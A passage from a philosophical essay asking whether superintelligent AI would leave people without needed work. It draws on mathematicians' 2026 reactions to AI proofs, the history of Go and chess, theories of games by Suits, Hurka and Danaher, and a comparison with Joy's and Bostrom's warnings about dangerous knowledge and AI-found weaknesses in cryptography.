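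In the same publication, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, complains that universities spent decades rewarding mathematicians for producing papers, and says it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at it. This is a good criticism of universities, and it also suggests that part of what mathematicians are losing is a way of earning status that they might not choose if they were designing one from scratch.

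On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more manuscripts across many fields of mathematics. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who had signed the declaration, said he had cried that night and woken his daughter. "They have annihilated my field of research," Thompson quotes him as saying. He is partly complaining that he is no longer needed, since the problems he might have worked on are gone. But a field is also a group of people who share problems and train their successors, and Duminil-Copin warned that young researchers would suffer most. A student of 22 may never get the chance to do anything comparable to what a famous mathematician has already achieved.

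Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Thompson about a letter in which Archimedes predicted that there would be "no lack of discoverers" to add to his theorems. Strogatz feels as though Archimedes had been writing to people like him and asking them to carry on. He grieves for this sense of a shared quest, which isn't quite any of the four things. A mathematician could have it without being first or best, and it involves more than understanding a proof alone. It is closest to being needed, though the people who need him are other mathematicians, past and future, who can't finish the work without successors.

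Lederman feels similarly about his own small part in human knowledge. He says he works in a backwater and can't follow everything the leading thinkers do, but he understands enough to feel part of a joint effort. He fears that a superintelligence's work would be as alien to him as ours is to a cockroach. If so, even understanding would be less secure than it looks. People could still study what humans had already discovered, and perhaps a simplified version of what the machines had, but they couldn't follow the most advanced work.

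Klainerman doesn't expect this. He thinks proving theorems was never the main purpose of mathematics, and gives the example of equations of the fifth degree and above. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the familiar kind can solve them, and Évariste Galois later explained why by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Mathematicians have almost forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman believes people will still choose the questions and invent the concepts even if machines do all the proving. He finds the Navier–Stokes solution technically impressive but says it adds little to our understanding of real fluids.

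That may describe the next few years well. Klainerman is arguing against Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist, who predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions. OpenAI's October release included work on the Riemann hypothesis, another of the million-dollar problems. Even a complete proof wouldn't refute Klainerman, since he was talking about concepts rather than proofs. But a superintelligence would by definition be better at inventing concepts too, so his optimism applies only if AI stops short of superintelligence.

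Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto was also "broadly optimistic that mathematics will survive and flourish" if mathematicians redesigned the institutions that reward good research. He wrote this in August, before the Navier–Stokes announcement, in an essay quoted in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026). His optimism is compatible with Aaronson's gloom, because mathematics could flourish as chamber music does, without anyone needing it for a practical purpose. Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student whose despair Kasirzadeh also describes, feared that mathematics would live on in just this way, as a quaint craft, while machines pushed the frontier.

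Many of the complaints that autumn were about credit and haste and had little to do with obsolescence. The medallists objected that companies rushed to announce solutions without properly describing the methods or earlier work behind them. Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem with AI assistance, credited two other mathematicians with the ideas behind his approach and described pressure to release his results before he had made the proofs readable. After the October release, mathematicians had to check hundreds of papers that came with little explanation. Duminil-Copin also warned that researchers might stop sharing ideas for fear that a company would use them to claim a result.

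The size of the protest is a poor measure of how many mathematicians feel obsolete, because many of the more than 7,200 people who had signed the declaration by 16 September may have done so out of anger at how the companies behaved. If OpenAI had waited a year, credited everyone and published clear proofs, Buckmaster and many of the signatories would have had far less to object to. But Aaronson would still not be needed to prove theorems, and Strogatz would still feel that someone else was answering Archimedes' letter.

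### Go and chess

Board game players faced superior machines years before mathematicians did. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, saying that he was "not at the top even if I become the number one". Karlan notes that he may also have had political reasons to leave Korean Go, but Lee's remark is about being the best, which is one of the four things a discoverer may value.

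Karlan thinks being best is worth little in itself. If the universe contained only five Go players, all of them bad, the best of them would be the greatest player of all time, but that would be worth almost nothing. If two superb players fought a long series of games and one always won narrowly, nearly all the value would lie in the games. Nobody thinks less of Usain Bolt because a fighter jet is faster. Karlan suggests that AlphaGo, like the jet, isn't the right kind of thing to compare with a human champion, since Go isn't difficult for it and it probably has no beliefs or reasons to act on.

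*Artificial achievements* (2023) disputes part of this. It argues that AlphaGo's victory has the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's own theory, and that the credit belongs to the program. If so, Lee lost his place to another achiever, not just to a piece of equipment. But Karlan's example of the five bad players would still show that the place wasn't worth much without the games.

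Other players mostly carried on. Machines have been better than people at chess for decades, yet Karlan reports that registrations on the largest chess website suggested the game had never been more popular. His figures come from 2020, when many people were stuck at home, so they show that computers hadn't driven people away, but not that computers made chess more attractive. Grandmasters took up new openings from the machines, and players increasingly played faster forms of the game. In Go, Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied millions of professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that players made better decisions and tried more new moves after AlphaGo appeared.

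So people don't have to lose interest or skill when a superior machine arrives. That is evidence against the prediction of a great deskilling, but it is only weak evidence about what scientists will do, because research differs from games. Nobody needs the result of a chess game for anything else. Spectators want to know which of two people will win, and a computer can't settle that by playing better. A patient waiting for a drug, however, doesn't care whether a human or a machine discovers it. Chess players can also always start a new game, whereas nobody can make an old discovery again except as an exercise.

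Research depends on outside support for the same reason. Before DeepMind's AlphaFold, biologists needed great skill and ingenuity to predict how a protein would fold. Karlan thinks this skill could be as admirable as ever, but universities paid people to acquire it because biology needed the predictions. Once a program supplies them, predicting protein folds may become something like a game that people can play for its own sake but no department will pay for. Karlan also fears that achievement will become a privilege of those who can afford the training and the best AI tools.

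The obsolescence argument assumes a best case in which everyone has enough money. A biologist who lost her salary could then keep working on protein folding at home, and an equal share of the gains would ease Karlan's worry about privilege. The biologist would be in much the same position as an amateur chess player, except that the chess player knowingly chose a game and she took up protein folding to find out something that nobody knew.

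## Games and other chosen difficulties as substitutes

A biologist whose skill nobody needs could keep predicting protein folds for the challenge, as other people do crosswords. If that gave her as much as her research did, the third premise of the obsolescence argument would be false for her, since it says nothing available to people would fully replace what they lose. The best-known argument for chosen difficulty as a replacement is in the philosopher Bernard Suits's book *The Grasshopper* (1978), which retells Aesop's fable of the ant that works all summer and the grasshopper that plays, and takes the grasshopper's side.

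### What makes something a game

Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka (2019) explains the definition in three parts. A game has a goal that you can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball ending up in a hole. Its rules forbid the easiest way of reaching that goal, so a golfer can't carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. The player accepts the rules because she wants to play the game they make possible, so a golfer doesn't wish she could use her hands.

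Without the last part, much drudgery would count as play. Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, give the example of a farmer who harvests his field by hand because he can't afford a machine. His method is inefficient, but he isn't playing a game, because he would buy a harvester if he could.

Lederman prefers to call games "artificial projects", and counts Amundsen's and Scott's journeys to the South Pole among them. The definition fits modern expeditions better than theirs. A woman who skis to the Pole today could fly, but she chooses not to because she wants to ski. Scott brought motor sledges and hauled his supplies on foot only after giving up on the sledges, which makes him more like the farmer. Amundsen used skis and dogs because they worked, and in 1926 he flew over the North Pole in an airship.

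So a journey that was necessary in one century can become a game in the next. Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), distinguishes "games by design", such as golf, from "games by default", which are useful activities that machines have made unnecessary. If machines could build any house instantly, bricklaying would become a game by default. But a bricklayer would be playing that game only if she accepted working without the machines. If she still wished that someone needed her walls, she would be doing her old job after it had lost its purpose.

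### The grasshopper's utopia

Suits imagines a world in which computers read people's minds and grant every wish, whether for a beautiful house or a complete understanding of the universe. He thinks people there would eventually get bored and go back to doing things the hard way. One of them takes up carpentry because building a house takes more skill than wishing for one. Suits concludes that games would fill the ideal life and are therefore the best thing in it.

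That conclusion doesn't follow. People who have eaten well may spend the evening playing cards, but this doesn't make cards better than food. Suits also reaches it partly by arguing that art, love and friendship would disappear once nothing was scarce, but friends could still want each other's company. Hurka thinks many other things are as valuable as games. But a critic of the third premise only has to show that games are good enough to replace what people lose, even if they aren't the highest good.

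Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, find a contradiction in Suits's book. Suits says a method is inefficient only if it uses more than necessary of something limited. A man who takes the long way home on a free evening isn't playing a game, though he might be if he were trying to get home before sunset. Nothing is limited in utopia, so no method is inefficient there, and nobody can play a game by Suits's own definition, which requires inefficient methods.

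Suits later suggested that games create their own scarcity, as when a card game limits the players to 52 cards. Erspamer and Ridge reply that this doesn't help. A utopian who merely wants a ball in a hole can have it there instantly without using up anything scarce. If she wants to win at golf, the rules don't forbid any quicker way to do it, because winning at golf means following the rules. They suggest adopting Hurka's proposed change, on which players accept the rules because the rules make the activity difficult. A hole-in-one is hard even if golf balls are free and the golfer has forever to practise.

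Suits had his own doubts about utopia. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, quotes a passage near the end of Suits's book in which the utopians decide that "if their lives were merely games, then those lives were scarcely worth living". They begin to believe that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, persuade others, and finally ban the computers. In time everyone considers carpentry and science vital work, and people play games only to fill the gaps.

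Suits describes the first carpenters as deluding themselves, so the story doesn't show that their lives really were worthless, though it suggests that a life of games might not satisfy people who know they are only playing games. After the ban, the carpenters are no longer deluded, because anyone who wants a house needs a carpenter, even though people created that need by passing a law.

### What Hurka thinks difficulty adds

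Hurka thinks fun is only part of the value of games, since it doesn't explain why people admire a great chess player or feel proud of a good round of golf. He borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could stimulate your brain to give you the experience of climbing Everest. If life on the machine would be missing something, that is partly because you would never actually do anything. Hurka concludes that reaching a goal in the real world is good in itself, and better when the goal is difficult.

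Bradford, Hurka's former student, thinks difficulty is good because it exercises the will. Hurka puts more weight on complexity and offers a way to score it. Each goal a person achieves earns 1 point, plus 1 for every smaller goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose a climber reaches a summit by stocking a high camp and finding a route, and each of those takes two smaller steps. The four steps earn 1 point each, the camp and the route earn 3 each, and the summit earns 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated successes would earn only 7. If a storm turns her back just below the top, she loses the summit's 7 points and keeps the other 10.

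The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how something trivial can be a great achievement. The sum doesn't depend on whether standing on a summit does anyone any good. Hurka would also add points for variety and precision, and give little credit for repetition. He admits he can't fully explain why people admire a weightlifter's strength but not a champion pie-eater's stomach.

He finds a further value in loving a good thing for what makes it good. A golfer who plays only for the prize money still does something difficult, but misses the further value of enjoying that difficulty.

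But Hurka accepts that games are in one way a lesser good. If freeing a nation and winning a chess tournament are equally hard, freeing the nation is the greater achievement, and not only because of what it does for other people. In Suits's utopia, people could play at medicine by doing everything a doctor does today, but anyone they cured could have been cured by pushing a button. On Hurka's view, then, chosen difficulty replaces part of what an achiever loses, but not the part that comes from producing something good. He thinks such a world might still be better overall than one where people need to work. That would be a case of compensation, and the third premise would survive.

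### Danaher's games and Bostrom's other purposes

Danaher argues that people should welcome the end of work, and he proposes a "utopia of games" to follow it. He calls it virtual because little depends on the outcomes of the games and everyone knows this, so it could include chess clubs and football leagues as well as computer simulations. Players would still have to plan and make decisions, and could show courage, generosity and ingenuity.

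Danaher admits that such a life would cut people off from curing diseases and making discoveries. In an early essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, he argues that this is less sad than it sounds. People take on moral projects because others are suffering, and they seek the truth because they are ignorant. In a world without suffering or ignorance, it would make sense for only games to be left. His argument is more convincing about suffering than about ignorance. Even if machines knew everything, each child would be born knowing nothing, and so would have knowledge to pursue besides games.

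Bostrom also includes games in his utopia, under the name "artificial purpose". In his Clearer Thinking interview, he grants that someone might call these purposes fake, since nobody needs a golf ball to go into eighteen holes. He therefore also looks for purposes that people don't simply invent for themselves.

Some reasons to take on a difficult task come from other people. If a friend asks you to speak at her wedding, an AI could write a better speech, but she may be disappointed that you put no thought into it, because she wanted something only you could give her. A sport can work the same way. Astral Codex Ten suggests that playing in a World Cup your community cares about is a more natural way to make a difference to others than having a friend pledge to be sad unless you climb a mountain.

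Traditions give people things to do that machines can't do for them. If robots performed a village's harvest dance every autumn, the villagers would have a show but wouldn't have kept up their tradition. Machines could preserve every word for a chestnut in the dialects of Lederman's Italian valley, but the dialects would still be dead unless people spoke them. A grandchild who learned them would be doing something for her grandparents that a recording couldn't.

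Religious commitments are stricter still, since nobody can send a robot to fast on Yom Kippur in their place. A reviewer at Astral Codex Ten wonders whether religion would survive a superintelligence that could find out which faith was true. If no faith were true, the fast would lose its original purpose, and if one were, going to church might feel like filing a tax return. The reviewer also asks how people would confess and atone if they could have their sinful desires removed. These are real difficulties for faith, but some people already fast mainly out of loyalty to their family or community, and they would still have that reason whatever was discovered about God.

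The last of Bostrom's purposes is to shape your own life, which he compares to making a work of art. The value of an artwork can depend on who made it, why and how, so a life a machine designed for you might lack something even if it looked the same from outside. Hurka finds a similar idea in Friedrich Nietzsche, who wrote that people need to "give style" to their characters and cared less whether the style was good than whether it held together. Lederman remembers when handwriting was part of who a person was, and fears that people will lose their own voices when machines help with everything they write. Someone who keeps writing her own clumsy letters because she wants them to be hers has a reason to write that better machines can't remove.

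Bostrom calls such reasons "quiet values". He thinks more urgent needs now hide them from people, as sunlight hides the stars. These purposes answer the third premise better than golf does, because some of them let people be needed again. Your friend will go without your speech if you don't write it. But these purposes mostly favour people who already have friends, a family or a tradition, and few of them would let a person help a stranger.

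### Games without stakes

Suits tells a story about two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, who try to fill their days with sport. They find the rules arbitrary and start to cheat, first by gluing down chess pieces and then by brawling over the board. They decide that the only game without artificial rules is a fight to the death, but their agreement to begin at dawn is itself a rule, since neither may attack earlier. The generals can't enjoy a game because nothing important depends on it, and many people might feel the same if games were all they had.

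Games can have stakes. A mountaineer may die, and Bostrom's zones without the protections of utopia would preserve that risk. But danger can make a climb more exciting without making it more important or useful. A surgeon's work matters because her patient might die, and it wouldn't matter more if her own life were at risk too.

A better reply is that stakes can come from other players. A goalkeeper who stops trying spoils the match for her ten teammates, who can't replace her with a machine and still have the game they wanted. That gives her a reason to try, though a much smaller one than a surgeon has.

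The objection applies in full only under deep redundancy. Until then, training for a marathon would still have a practical benefit, such as a healthier heart. Danaher doubts that any society would eliminate all practical needs. He suggests that people with free food and housing would still want status and might pursue it as hard as people now pursue money. Games would then have real stakes, but not everyone could win, and spending a lifetime losing might be no better than working a bad job.

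### Skill without practice

A machine might also let people skip the effort. It could put the ability to play a sonata directly into a woman's brain, or give her the satisfaction of having spent a year learning it.

Bostrom proposes making the effort part of the goal. If someone wants to learn a sonata by practising, a brain implant can't do it for her, just as a helicopter can't climb a mountain for a climber. This is correct, but it changes her goal. Most people put up with practising scales because they want to be able to play. If an implant could give them that ability, they would need to value the scales themselves, or the experience of slowly getting better. Some musicians do, but others might find that they had only ever wanted to play.

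If all she wanted was to feel proud, she would lose nothing by accepting the offer of satisfaction. Bostrom takes this possibility more seriously than most people do, and says that pleasure may be the most important thing in utopia. She has a reason to refuse only if she cares about having really learned the piece. Nozick's experience machine was meant to show that people do care about really doing things, as well as about how their lives feel.

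Astral Codex Ten raises a related worry about sport. If a computer could predict from an athlete's genes and training exactly how much he could lift in two years, a championship would only test which of a few people with ideal genes had never missed a session. One of them might lose because he went to his mother's funeral. If people could buy new bodies, the richest might win, and athletes would spend their time arguing about which improvements counted as cheating.

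Sports already have such arguments about drugs and equipment, and they survive by drawing a line somewhere. Prediction would also harm spectators' suspense more than athletes' effort. Nearly everyone who enters a marathon knows they won't win but can still care about finishing. The reviewer concedes that team games would be harder to predict. Danaher points out that a machine that has solved a game doesn't spoil it for people who can't follow the solution.

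Installing skills and predicting athletes perfectly would take technology available only under deep redundancy. But drugs and entertainment already supply some effortless satisfaction, and better versions of them could arrive long before anyone can install the ability to play a sonata.

### Sisyphus with an end in sight

Knell and Rüther object that games can make people happy without making their lives meaningful. They think a meaningful life needs some connection with goodness, truth or beauty, and that Danaher's games are trivial by definition. They imagine that the gods let Sisyphus's stone roll back a million times, but leave it at the top on the next attempt. Sisyphus then has a reachable goal and a huge artificial obstacle, so they say his task meets the definition of a game, yet it seems as meaningless as before.

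This version of Sisyphus isn't playing a game, however, because the gods force him to push the stone. He doesn't accept the obstacle for the sake of the activity, any more than the farmer without a harvester does. Even if he had volunteered, his task would be a poor game, because he only repeats the same push, and Hurka gives little credit for repetition. A woman who chose to climb a different mountain each summer would be a fairer test, and her life doesn't seem meaningless.

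Knell and Rüther could reply that the climber is fit, proud and happy, but that none of this is the same as meaning. They would have a point if she did nothing but climb. Wolf, who counts basketball among the things worth loving, would see more meaning in her climbing. But even someone who agrees with Wolf could think that a life divided between climbing and caring for other people is more meaningful than one spent only on climbing.

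The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much of life games have to fill. Knell and Rüther themselves expect people to keep caring for and teaching one another after most jobs have gone, so games would be one activity among several. The objection is much stronger under deep redundancy. But even then people could love one another and study as well as play, so it counts against a life made up entirely of games, which few people would have to lead.

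### What people do with free time

Even if demanding pursuits could replace most of what people get from work, people's present habits give some reason to doubt that they would take them up. In the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for everything they did in a day, television takes up about half of leisure time, at more than two and a half hours a day, while sport and exercise take about twenty minutes. Americans over 65, most of whom no longer work, watch television for around four hours a day.

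These averages don't show that people without jobs would be wasting their lives. Someone who comes home tired may watch television because she has no energy left for the cello, and some older people are too ill for anything strenuous. An average also hides the woman who sings in a choir two nights a week and watches television on the other five. But retired people have the time, and on average they have spent much of it on something easy. The Americans who received $1,000 a month also spent most of their extra free time on leisure.

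Danaher suggests looking to the very rich, who already have almost unlimited goods and services. But many of them became rich because they liked working and competing, which makes them an awkward guide. Some seem to keep competing, as in Bostrom's example of billionaires who each want the longest yacht. People who inherited their money would be a better comparison, but Keynes based his verdict that most of them had failed at leisure on his own impressions. People in general have also shown limited interest in free time. Bostrom estimates that they work perhaps a quarter less than when Keynes was writing, and have taken most of the gains from higher productivity as extra consumption.

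Spending on video games, however, is some evidence that people don't always prefer to avoid effort. People spent more than $109 billion on video games in 2017, according to Hurka, and many of those games are hard, so players are paying for the difficulty. But we can't tell from the figure how many of them were mastering something and how many were passing the time.

Bostrom proposes, as Hammerton describes it, a "leisure culture" that would teach people to enjoy hobbies, art, nature, sport and conversation. Schools now largely prepare children for jobs, so how adults use their evenings may be a poor guide to what people raised differently would do. Suits thought that people should start designing the games of the future now. Yorke (2018), in *Bernard Suits on Capacities*, takes him to mean games that bring out abilities nothing else requires, and imagines a sport that people play by flexing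 their back muscles. Better games and better schools might help, but neither would make people practise when they don't feel like it.

A job makes people do difficult things on days when they would rather not. Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. A choir that expects its members at seven can supply a little of that structure, and so can a rowing crew that can't go out with an empty seat. People might keep up a demanding pursuit for decades in such a group but stop after a month if they relied on willpower, as many people with gym memberships do.

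It may matter less than it seems if many people choose something easy. According to *Games and the Good Life*, Tasioulas disagrees with Hurka and thinks that play is good in itself, and that success in a game is valuable because play is valuable. If so, a family's clumsy game of cricket on the beach could be well worth playing. A toll collector who watches television after losing her job may not have lost much achievement, since her job offered little. The people with the most to lose are those who did difficult work because somebody needed it and who wouldn't choose to do anything as difficult.

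Unlike the worries about brain implants, this worry arises as soon as the jobs are gone. Deep redundancy might even make it less serious, because brain-editing technology could give people more drive. A woman might take a drug that made her eager to practise the cello every morning. She would be somewhat like Taylor's Sisyphus, whom the gods drugged into loving his stone, except that learning the cello is worth loving.

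## How the argument differs from warnings about dangerous knowledge

The obsolescence argument doesn't require an AI system to injure anyone, though many other warnings about AI concern injury. One of these, the warning about dangerous knowledge, is easy to mistake for the obsolescence argument because both give people a reason to wish that machines would discover less.

1. A superintelligence would reveal powerful knowledge.
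2. Some people would misuse or mishandle it.
3. The harm could be catastrophic.
4. So people should withhold the knowledge, or not seek it.

Warnings about dangerous knowledge concern true information whose spread raises the risk of serious harm because someone may misuse or mishandle it, such as a recipe for a deadly virus. A machine's proof that leaves a mathematician with nothing to work on usually isn't dangerous in this sense, even if she wishes the machine had never found it.

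### Joy's warnings

The well-known essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) contains both arguments. It begins with a passage that disturbed Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people, so that "no human effort will be necessary". Joy then discovered that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people, had written the passage. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

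In the passage, Kaczynski predicts that people may come to depend so heavily on machines' decisions that turning the machines off would amount to suicide. Or a small elite may control the machines and, if it is ruthless, exterminate everyone else as a useless burden. A kind elite would instead meet everyone's physical needs, make sure they all had a wholesome hobby, and "treat" anyone still dissatisfied. Kaczynski thought life would then be so purposeless that people would need biological or psychological engineering to put up with it.

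Only Kaczynski's prediction about the kind elite resembles the obsolescence argument, and even that prediction includes a loss of freedom. He compares the engineered people to domestic animals. If people shared power fairly, nobody would force treatment on them, but they might still have only hobbies to keep them busy.

Joy soon turns from purposelessness to extinction. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Most of the remaining essay is about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of atoms. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy feared that knowledge alone would be enough to cause mass destruction with the new technologies. He also feared that one person could start something nobody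 could stop, because engineered organisms and tiny robots could copy themselves. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Joy considers and rejects some defences. If people fled to other planets, they might take their problems along. A nanotechnological immune system for the Earth might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. He concludes that people should give up the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, as the United States gave up biological weapons.

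Every step of that reasoning is about destruction. Joy returns to purpose near the end and says that people need meaningful challenges to be happy, but he doesn't offer this as another reason to stop the research. If anything, it is a drawback of stopping, since he adds that people would have to find other outlets for their creativity.

Joy's memories are closer to the obsolescence argument than his reasoning is. As a graduate student he often wrote software all night, and at the best moments he felt that the program was already in the machine and he only had to release it. In the 1980s he read that nanotechnology would one day make almost anything cheaply and cure almost any disease. This calmed him, because if the problems were going to be solved anyway, he needn't stay up all night working on them and might as well enjoy life. So at least one gifted engineer welcomed the thought of being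 less needed, though he still had plenty of useful work to do.

Joy also described his worries to a friend, the computer designer Danny Hillis, who replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That is a serious answer to the obsolescence argument, because people who grow up without work that others need may not miss it, but it doesn't address the fear of an engineered plague.

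### Drawing a black ball

Bostrom wrote about dangerous knowledge as a separate subject long before *Deep Utopia*. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. So can a bare idea, because just learning that a nuclear bomb is possible would help a capable team build one.

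*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a later paper by Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody can put a ball back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one.

Bostrom illustrates the risk of dangerous knowledge by imagining that nuclear bombs were easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Luckily, a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. If it had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, Szilard would have had to keep his idea secret. But his colleagues would have been unlikely to stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would have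 spread the secret.

According to the paper, three facts about the present world make a black ball dangerous. States can't reliably stop every individual from breaking the law. No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy a city even if it did them great harm.

Bostrom thinks only far stronger policing and global governance could protect a vulnerable world from every kind of black ball. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for signs of mass murder. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's output. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this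 way and warns of the downsides of relying too much on governance.

### If people were wise and careful

The two arguments differ most clearly if we imagine that everyone is wise and careful, so that nobody wants to destroy a city or handles a virus carelessly. The second premise of the danger argument would then be false, and there would be little reason to withhold anything. Joy accepted this when he wrote that the new powers would be far less troubling if people had gained more collective wisdom. The obsolescence argument would still hold, because a machine that operates better than any surgeon makes even wise and careful surgeons unnecessary.

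But the danger goes away only if almost everyone is wise. Suppose 10,000 people would use some new weapon, and the number of users it takes to ruin civilisation could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. If half of the 10,000 became peaceful, that would prevent disaster only if the number required was between 5,000 and 10,000. This covers about 0.3 of one of the four tenfold ranges, so the risk would fall by only about 7.5%. Bostrom reasons in the same way and suggests a figure of 5% or 10%.

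People must also be able to trust one another. Two sensible governments might each launch a nuclear attack because each feared the other was about to. Bostrom says this would be much less alarming if rival powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

Even wise people who trust one another can make mistakes. Before an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, scientists calculated that the explosion would be equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, and 8 million at most. It came to 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Bostrom has a separate category for inventions that well-coordinated people would choose to use because they had miscalculated the risks. So some of the danger argument still applies unless people are also lucky, or have a superintelligence that correctly checks their calculations.

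Wisdom could prevent obsolescence too, but only if people gave up some of what the machines could do for them. Wise people might foresee the loss of needed work and decide to keep some for themselves, as the inhabitants of Suits's utopia did when they banned the computers that built their houses. If they kept surgery for human surgeons, some patients would have worse operations. They would be declining to use the machines, whereas using them safely removes the danger with little loss of benefit.

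| | Danger argument | Obsolescence argument |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | People misuse or mishandle what they learn | Machines meet needs that people used to meet |
| Would perfectly safe use remove it? | Yes | No |
| How likely is it? | Uncertain and much disputed | Likely if a superintelligence works well and people use it freely |
| Who bears it? | Possibly everyone, including people who never used the AI | Mainly people who valued being needed and have few other sources of purpose |
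| What would cure it? | Secrecy, surveillance, cooperation between states, or wiser people | Leaving some needs for people to meet, or finding something that fully replaces being needed |

### Weapons, cures and detective stories

The only problem with publishing a weapon recipe is that someone might use it. Instructions for making a lethal virus could lead to deaths, but nobody loses a purpose by reading them. If everyone were wise and careful, the instructions would do no harm and might help someone design a vaccine.

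A cure that ends a profession does harm even if nobody misuses it. If a single pill prevented tooth decay for life, dentists would have far less to do, however wise they were. One discovery can both make work unnecessary and create danger. Bostrom points out that even medical advances that save infants can carry a risk of overpopulation and conflict. A government that prevented the conflict would not help a doctor whose skills the advance had made unnecessary.

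A spoiler, such as the solution to a detective story, is harder to classify. Bostrom recalls that when his father missed an important football match because of work, he would avoid the news so that he could enjoy the repeat. Bostrom's grandfather, who had watched it live, could never resist dropping hints, and Bostrom's father would guess who had won. Bostrom calls this a "spoiler hazard", the risk that someone reveals the truth too early and destroys fun that depends on not knowing it. Knowing the score did the harm even though nobody used it to hurt anyone, much as a scientist might lose something because a machine has told her the answer.

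Part of what a scientist would lose is like this, as Gowers's happy ignorance of Euler's proof suggests. But spoilers are fairly easy to avoid. A reader needn't turn to the last page, and a grandfather can keep quiet. A superintelligence could likewise withhold its answers until someone asked for them, so that children could go on puzzling over cubes.

However, keeping the answers secret wouldn't by itself make anyone needed. Someone reading a detective novel doesn't mind that the author already knows who the murderer is, because she never thought the author needed her help to find out. But a medical researcher works in the belief that patients need what she may discover. If a machine has already supplied the drug, it can leave her to work out how the drug works, but the patients no longer depend on her. If the machine withholds the drug too, she is needed again, but patients die while she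 looks for it.

The spoiler hazard therefore covers the pleasure of finding something out, but not the value of discovering something others don't know. Bostrom's category of information hazards is also wider than dangerous knowledge, since it includes harms as mild as spoiling a football match.

A superintelligence that didn't trust people with virology might supply everyone with excellent vaccines but explain none of them, so that nobody could learn from it how to make a virus. This would remove much of the danger but make obsolescence worse. Virologists would no longer be needed, and they couldn't study what the machine had discovered. Knell and Rüther counted such study among the sources of meaning that would survive the end of work.

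Giving people meaningful work can also spread dangerous knowledge. If a superintelligence taught everyone virology so that they could understand its work and perhaps join in, it would give people something worthwhile to do, but it would also teach the few who wanted to start a plague.

### Codes and theorems in 2026

By late 2026 AI companies were already withholding some of their models' findings. Encryption keeps messages private because breaking it requires solving mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Anyone who found a fast enough method could read other people's bank details, so a mathematical discovery can help someone steal.

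In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. Although they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, they supported a faster move to newer standards based on different mathematics.

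The companies withheld the knowledge, as the danger argument recommends, but defended seeking it because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. Joy wanted people to stop looking for some kinds of knowledge altogether. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) sides with the companies and argues that testing codes hard makes them stronger. The companies also cite her view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. These arguments are persuasive about codes, which engineers can replace, but would be less so about Szilard's imaginary bomb, because there might be no defence against it.

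Like Szilard, the companies had to raise an alarm without revealing the reason for it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) describes the rumours that spread in the absence of details, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting to communicate. Waiting is also risky, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide a secret may infer that it is valuable, as Bostrom had warned.

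Some discoveries about codes are safe to publish. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic released separate results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand future quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers reviewed them in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). One result is a new attack on certain lattice problems. It means that enlarging the codes in a certain way would increase their security against quantum computers much more slowly than experts had believed. But the attack is useless in practice against the current US standards. Even 2^1000 steps on a quantum computer, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions. Other results gave more reason to trust a different type of lattice code. The panel expects the attack to improve, but it welcomed the research.

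If everyone were honest, nobody would try to read anyone else's messages, so these weaknesses wouldn't matter and cryptographers would have little to do, with or without AI. Human malice also creates a good deal of necessary work for locksmiths, judges and soldiers, so people in a wiser world would be slightly closer to obsolescence than we are.
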